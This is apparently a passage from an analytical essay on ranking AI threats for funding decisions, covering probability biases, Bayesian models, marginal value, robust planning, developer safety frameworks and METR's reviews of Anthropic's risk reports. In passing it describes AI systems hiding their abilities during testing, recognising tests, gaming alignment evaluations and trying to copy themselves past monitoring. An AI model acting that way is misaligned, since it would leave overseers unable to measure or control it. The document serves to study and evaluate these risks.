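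Other experiments had mixed results. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students gave more accurate and more consistent probabilities when they built them up from conditional ones. Connolly and Dean asked programming students how long their projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1 per cent tails of the students' estimates, which the students had considered almost impossible, and splitting the projects into tasks didn't help. Splitting a problem into parts may therefore improve a best guess without making people more realistic about how wrong it could be.

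Multiplying the estimated probabilities of a chain of steps can make an event look too likely or too unlikely, depending on the steps. Some critics argue that a long chain reliably makes an event look too unlikely, because six steps at 70 per cent each give only 12 per cent and an analyst can reach almost any low number by adding more steps. But under the model of judgement used earlier to explain the unpacking effect, in which people pull their estimates towards one half, the product is too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely. With the same settings as before, people would put a true 90 per cent at 86, so the product of six such steps would fall from 53 to 40 per cent. They would put a true 10 per cent at 14, so the product of three such steps would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2.7 in 1,000.

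### What the diagram leaves out

**Missing pathways.** In a fuller Bayesian network, analysts can include a small probability for routes to harm that they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity, although they acknowledged that they hadn't found every route. Zero is certainly too low, though any figure would have been doubtful because people are bad at judging what is missing from a fault tree.

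For this reason, participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested treating many current results as lower bounds. Lower bounds make ranking difficult, because a threat that does at least $10 million of harm a year could still be larger than one that does at least $30 million. A threat could also rank higher just because somebody has mapped it better. Cybersecurity has a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which Murray and colleagues built on, but nothing similar exists for biological attacks or loss of control.

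The skilled attacker in the hospital example is one common cause. AI itself is another, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. To represent every such link, analysts must consider each pair of factors. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have 45. Most current models instead assume the factors are independent. Murray and colleagues, for example, leave out the likelihood that more criminals would try an attack once it succeeded more often.

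If an AI hides its abilities during testing, or the testers don't try hard enough to bring them out, every numerical model that uses its scores will produce estimates that are too low. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others in a full model.

**Adaptive attackers.** A diagram shows one plan of attack against one set of defences, but both sides change their plans. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and lock its victims' data. It now increasingly just steals the data and threatens to publish it, which backups can't prevent. A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Analysts can add separate boxes for each time period, but then they need many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement that important news should trigger an update, even if none is scheduled.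 A much more capable AI or a new kind of attack would qualify.

### The argument over numbers

Supporters of these models accept that the inputs are guesses, but argue that people guess anyway and that stating a guess as a number lets others see it. A model can also help two officials who disagree about ransomware find the step on which they differ.

A numerical prediction can also turn out to be wrong. If a model implies a tenfold rise in damage and no rise is visible, the discrepancy needs an explanation. One of the SaferAI models implies that ransomware gangs will each carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which they steal and lock data, once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. This kind of test is practical for common crimes but not for attacks that succeed once in several years,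 let alone catastrophes. Even for common crimes, the cause of any rise would be open to dispute because AI and crime are both changing so fast.

The critics' main worry is false precision. Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more detailed models, which could give a false sense of accuracy while depending heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. The arithmetic supports this concern. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 52 per cent of the time. If the chance is 95 per cent, which few experts could reliably tell from 98, the attack succeeds 19 per cent of the time.

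Both sides are partly right. The diagram and the list of inputs expose the model's assumptions, but the headline figure doesn't show them, and officials are likely to remember that figure. The unit could publish it only as a range, next to the two or three inputs that affect it most.

Researchers can also check parts of a model when they can't check the whole. In an uplift study, for example, novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI's help, and researchers can compare the difference in results with what the experts predicted. Jackson and colleagues consider these tests underexplored. They also recommend building several models with different structures, as climate scientists do, because differences between the models' results show which assumptions matter.

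### Comparing scenarios, or only safeguards

A model needs to be much more accurate to rank two scenarios than to rank two safeguards within one scenario. Suppose the unit models its pathogen release and its network attack using three factors each, and every factor is uncertain by threefold, as in the hospital example. If the errors are independent, the ratio between the two totals has a 90 per cent range of about 15-fold either way. The unit initially estimated that the pathogen release would cause ten times as many expected deaths as the network attack, which is within that range.

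The pathogen release would still have about a 92 per cent chance of being the larger risk, or 79 per cent if the errors within each scenario moved together. A unit that has to choose could reasonably act on those odds, but they assume that nothing is missing from either diagram and depend on the threefold ranges being accurate. The two models should also measure the same kind of harm over the same period and use estimates from the same people. The unit shouldn't expect a usable total for scenarios with no clear sequence of steps, such as the gradual loss of human decision-making. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time.

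Within one scenario, many of the errors cancel. Take the hospital attack with AI, where expected harm is $30 million a year, and suppose the unit can afford one of three measures:

| Measure | Reduction in expected harm | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the success of fake emails | 32% | $9.6 million |
| Halve the success of attacks through the website | 14% | $4.3 million |
| Halve the chance that attackers destroy the backups | 50% | $15 million |

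If each successful attack really costs $500 million, all three savings are ten times as large and their order stays the same. The order also stays the same if the number of attacks is wrong. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues regard it as a good sign when separate models agree on which safeguard is best, even if their totals are very different.

The order can still change if the diagram is wrong. Protecting the backups does nothing against criminals who only steal data. If such theft accounted for more than about 36 per cent of the harm, stopping the fake emails would save more. To use this result, the analysts only need to judge whether the share is above or below 36 per cent, and whether criminals would switch to theft once the backups were safe.

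## From a ranking to a decision

Suppose the unit has ranked the pathogen release at the top, with 2,000 expected deaths a year, and the network attack below it, with 200. The unit still doesn't know which to fund first, because a grant removes only part of a threat, and some threats are much easier to reduce than others.

### What the next grant prevents

The unit has two $10 million grants to give. In this invented example, most DNA sellers already screen their orders, so a first grant for more screening would cut the pathogen risk by 2 per cent and prevent an average of 40 deaths a year. Few hospitals keep offline backups, so a first grant for those would cut the harm from the network attack by 30 per cent and prevent an average of 60 deaths a year. A second grant for either threat would do less, because the first would have paid for the easiest work.

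| Expected deaths prevented a year | Pathogen release | Network attack |
|---|---|---|
| First grant | 40 | 60 |
| Second grant | 30 | 35 |

The unit should therefore give its first grant to the second-ranked threat and the other to the pathogen release, for a total of 100 deaths prevented. Giving both grants to the top-ranked threat would prevent only 70.

Economists call the benefit of the next unit of effort its marginal value. Ranking threats by size gives the right order for funding if a grant removes the same share of every threat. In the example, the pathogen release is ten times as large a threat as the network attack, so the network attack should get the first grant only if the money removes more than ten times as large a share of it as of the pathogen release. The share is 15 times as large, so the network attack should be funded first.

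The unit still needs to know the size of each threat. If the pathogen release really caused 6,000 expected deaths a year, its first grant would prevent 120 of them and it should receive both grants. To calculate marginal value, the unit must also estimate the share of the threat that the money would remove, which published rankings rarely include. The 272-expert Delphi study, for example, did not collect this estimate.

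### When one guess decides everything

In the four-scenario example used to test the likelihood-impact matrix, the pandemic had 5,000 expected deaths over ten years, and loss of control would kill a billion people. Loss of control therefore outranks the pandemic if its probability over that period is greater than 5,000 divided by a billion, which is 0.0005 per cent, or 1 in 200,000.

One form of sensitivity analysis works out how far an input can move before the answer changes. The analysts' estimate for loss of control was 0.1 per cent, 200 times the threshold, so they can disagree about whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.01 per cent without changing the order. The order would also hold if the pandemic were ten times more likely, because the threshold would rise to only 0.005 per cent, a twentieth of the estimate for loss of control.

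Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave an estimate above the threshold. They put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, which, spread evenly, is about 0.016 per cent a decade, or roughly 30 times the threshold. But the median answer of the American graduates who filled in "1 in X" was far below it. So the ranking is the same for the sceptics and the worried group, but it might change if the question is asked differently.

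The funding decision also depends on how much of each risk the money would remove. Suppose $10 million would prevent a tenth of the pandemic's expected deaths, or 500 deaths. If the chance of loss of control is 0.1 per cent, the same money would prevent more expected deaths there if it removed more than 0.05 per cent of the risk. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it would have to remove more than 5 per cent. Nobody knows what share it would remove, so the decision depends on two guesses, that share and the chance of loss of control.

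The unit could pay for research before it chooses. Suppose $10 million would remove 1 per cent of the loss-of-control risk. The worried experts put the probability of loss of control at 0.1 per cent, the sceptics put it at practically zero, and the unit can't tell who is right. The money would prevent 10,000 expected deaths if the worried experts are right and none if the sceptics are. The table shows how many expected deaths each choice would prevent, and how many more the unit would prevent by finding out who is right before choosing.

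| Chance that the worried experts are right | Fund pandemic work | Fund loss-of-control work | Find out, then choose | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5,000 | 5,250 | 250 |
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 975 | 475 |
| 1% | 500 | 100 | 595 | 95 |

In the middle row, the unit has a 5 per cent chance of learning that the worried experts are right and preventing 10,000 deaths. Otherwise it funds pandemic work and prevents 500, so on average it prevents 975. Information is worth most in this row because the two choices look equally good without it. The information would be worth nothing if the unit would make the same choice whatever it learned.

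These values are upper limits, because no study will settle who is right about loss of control. The unit may learn more from studying the safeguard. Researchers can test this year whether a monitoring system catches a model trying to copy itself, even if they can't measure how often a model will try.

Critics object that expected harm lets one guessed probability decide the result. Analysts who can't tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 are unlikely to know whether a risk is above or below 1 in 200,000. Anyone who wants a scenario to rank first can also raise its estimated death toll. If loss of control killed all eight billion people, it would outrank the pandemic at any probability above 1 in 1.6 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However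 unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it.

The problem applies less to loss of control than to the mugging, because many forecasters give loss of control a probability well above the threshold, and they didn't choose their figures to win an argument. Still, the objection is a good reason not to commit the whole budget based on a probability nobody can check. The unit could cap the share for any one such scenario, although by its own estimates this may lead to more deaths. It could also look for measures whose value depends less on that probability.

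### Measures that work in many futures

Robust decision making starts from the possible actions instead of the most likely future. Analysts write many different scenarios, test each action in all of them, and look for actions that do acceptably well in most. They then examine the scenarios where a promising action fails, improve the action, and test it again. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at RAND in 2003 for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities.

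The unit could try this on its own five scenarios without estimating any probabilities. DNA screening helps only with the pathogen release. Offline backups help with the network attack, and perhaps with the escaped model and the faulty model. A standing incident team, with agreed contacts at AI companies and the power to order a cloud provider to shut a system down, could help with all four sudden disasters. If "acceptable" means helping in at least three scenarios, screening fails and the other two pass.

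In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to governments' responses to AI crises. They argue that governments usually predict and then act, ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those at the top. Britain's preparations for influenza, for example, didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as Covid-19 was.

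The August 2026 paper covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-aided biological attacks and AI-aided cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers chose three factors with two values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, as the unit did when it crossed factors to find gaps in its list. For loss of control, the factors were whether a few actors or many had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers chose the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

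The researchers committed to the factors because hand-picked scenarios can distort a plan. Of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners used in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them was also weighted toward terrorism.

They then listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "AI systems in use". Raters answer up to five questions about each capability in each scenario:

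- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it because nothing could take its place?
- How effective would it be, from 1 (negligible) to 3 (major)?
- How much harm would using it do to others, from 1 (low) to 3 (severe)?

A decision rule uses these answers to rank the capabilities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it is needed there and is rated at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for harm to others. The capability that passes in the largest share of scenarios ranks first. A government with other priorities can apply a different rule to the same ratings, such as counting only capabilities rated 3 for effectiveness.

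In the pilot, the research team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. When only decisive capabilities counted, however, mobilising institutions fell to 4 per cent of scenarios, or about one scenario, and containing AI systems already in use came first with 32 per cent. The capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were all forms of containment.

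Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. The gap between what the scenarios needed and what a competent government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological attacks and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. Scenarios within a class differed from each other about as much as the classes did. A planner who funds "loss of control" as a single item could therefore miss differences among its scenarios as large as those between loss of control and cyberattacks.

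Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could act before it agrees on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept, provided the order stays the same under different rules in a full study. The pilot is weaker support for this than it looks, because the rules overlap. Four of the five rules compared accept any capability with an effectiveness of at least 2. The order changed only under the fifth, which required a 3.

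The scores for effectiveness and harm are also ordinal. Mengesha and colleagues handle them better than most risk matrices do, because they use cut-offs, which depend only on the order of the categories, instead of adding or multiplying the scores. But they count every pass equally, so a capability that helps in ten national emergencies ranks above one that helps in five extinction scenarios. Any measure that requires only money and effort also gets the lowest rating for harm to others, whether it costs $1 million or $1 billion. The final list therefore shows which capabilities are useful but not the marginal value of funding them, and Mengesha and colleagues say that it gives an ordering, not an allocation of resources.

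Counting every scenario once doesn't entirely remove probabilities either, because it gives all scenarios the same weight. Splitting one cyberattack scenario into three would therefore favour the capabilities that stop cyberattacks. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that weighting the scenarios would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid.

Even so, their practical advice is sensible and cheap to follow. Governments can decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check whether that institution has working contacts at AI companies and in allied countries. The unit could buy a few measures like these first, then allocate the rest of its budget by marginal value, using a range for each probability.

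### How AI developers choose their scenarios

AI companies face a similar decision before they release a model, and most large developers publish a safety framework that explains how they make it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives priority to a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that met these criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

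Meta used nearly the same criteria in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 but did not require the risk to be measurable. It started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, then wrote threat scenarios that could lead to them. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* traced the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identified the minimum capabilities it would need. It also covered harmful manipulation and AI that resists human control.

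Criteria like these filter scenarios but don't rank them. The unit's fifth scenario, the gradual transfer of decisions to AI, would probably fail OpenAI's test because it is slow and hard to measure, however much harm it might do. Which of the passing scenarios gets attention first depends largely on which threshold a model reaches first, even if another scenario has greater expected harm.

Each threshold works as an if-then rule. OpenAI's "high" level, for example, means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the company promises safeguards before releasing such a model. At the "critical" level, a model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development too. Meta's highest level applied to a model that would uniquely enable one of Meta's threat scenarios, and the company promised to stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce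 the risk. A company can follow these rules without forecasting when a model will reach a threshold. But it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable just below the threshold, and none of these three frameworks gave a numerical probability of harm that the company would accept.

Anthropic has moved towards reporting regularly on its risks. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the chances of misalignment with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of numbers.

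In December 2025, SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. It would score only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risks, the part closest to ranking them, compared with 75 per cent for governance.

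The evaluators found three common gaps. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Safeguards against loss of control were mostly research plans. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which would allow standards to fall across the industry if each company matched the others.

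These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. SaferAI also drew its criteria from a risk-management framework it had helped develop, and different weights would give different totals. The specific gaps are therefore more informative than the difference between, say, 18 and 22 per cent.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, has since dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a public argument over this change, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The company may need that flexibility, but an outsider can no longer predict what it would do by reading the threshold.

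Governments now refer to such frameworks in their rules. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as one. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires more. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act; Meta refused. For the most advanced models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. For each risk, they must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and compare the result with acceptance criteria chosen in advance.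 If the risk isn't acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

This covers most of the steps that SaferAI found missing, but it doesn't require numbers. A signatory may give its estimate as a probability distribution or as a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high". A company could therefore follow the code and still produce a ranking with all the faults of an ordinal grid.

### An audit of one risk report

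Testing organisation METR's October review of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what an outside auditor can and can't establish (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, after calling it very low in February.

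METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. The reason matters as much as the verdict, because a risk that is low due to limited ability will not stay low as models improve, whereas a good safeguard might still work on the next model. A reader who saw only the word "low" could not tell how soon the conclusion would stop being true.

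The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would probably have rated the risk "low" either way, the rating is weak evidence, like the absence of signs of hidden aims in the hospital case.

A related difficulty is that the strength of Anthropic's conclusion depends on whether its supporting arguments are independent. The report calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four arguments. Taken separately, two support the judgement that it is unlikely and two that it is somewhat unlikely. For illustration, suppose a reader starts at 50 per cent, and that an "unlikely" argument alone would lower this to 20 per cent and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35. Together, the four arguments lower the probability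 to about 2 per cent if they are independent, but only to about 20 if they all depend on the same evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one argument at once.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A company may have good reasons to withhold details of its security, but readers should not assume that the missing evidence resembles what the company publishes.

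Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review, but METR states that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the previous report in its May review. It agreed that Anthropic's models at the time posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the report didn't give enough evidence for this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

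In November, METR examined the same threat in the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An if-then threshold can fail in practice because experts can disagree about whether its condition has been met, even though the rule seems to remove the need for prediction.

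The reviewers had far more access this time, but readers did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

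Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. They report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. She is right that an auditor can't certify a company against a standard that doesn't exist, but METR's reviews were useful because they found a miscounted survey answer, a conclusion that depended on the models' limited abilities, and a threshold that models might already have crossed.

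### What to ask of a published ranking

A reader can ask the same kind of questions about any ranking of AI threats, whether it comes from a company, a government or an expert panel.

1. Does each entry specify a chain of events, the smallest harm that counts and a time period?
2. Who chose the list, how did they look for what was missing, and does the order survive merging or splitting a few entries?
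3. Where did the likelihoods come from, and how far did the people who supplied them disagree?
4. If there are scores, what do they stand for, and did the publisher add them, multiply them or use them as cut-offs?
5. Which single estimate would change the top of the list, and by how much would it have to move? A publisher who can't answer hasn't done a sensitivity analysis.
6. Would the method have given a different answer if the danger were greater?
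7. What evidence did the publisher withhold? If an outside reviewer saw it, the reader should find out whether it made the reviewer more or less worried, and whether the publisher could block the review.
8. What will the publisher do because of the ranking, and how much harm will that prevent for the money? If it would do the same thing with the list in reverse order, the ranking has no bearing on the decision.
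9. When does the ranking expire, and what events would make its authors redo it?
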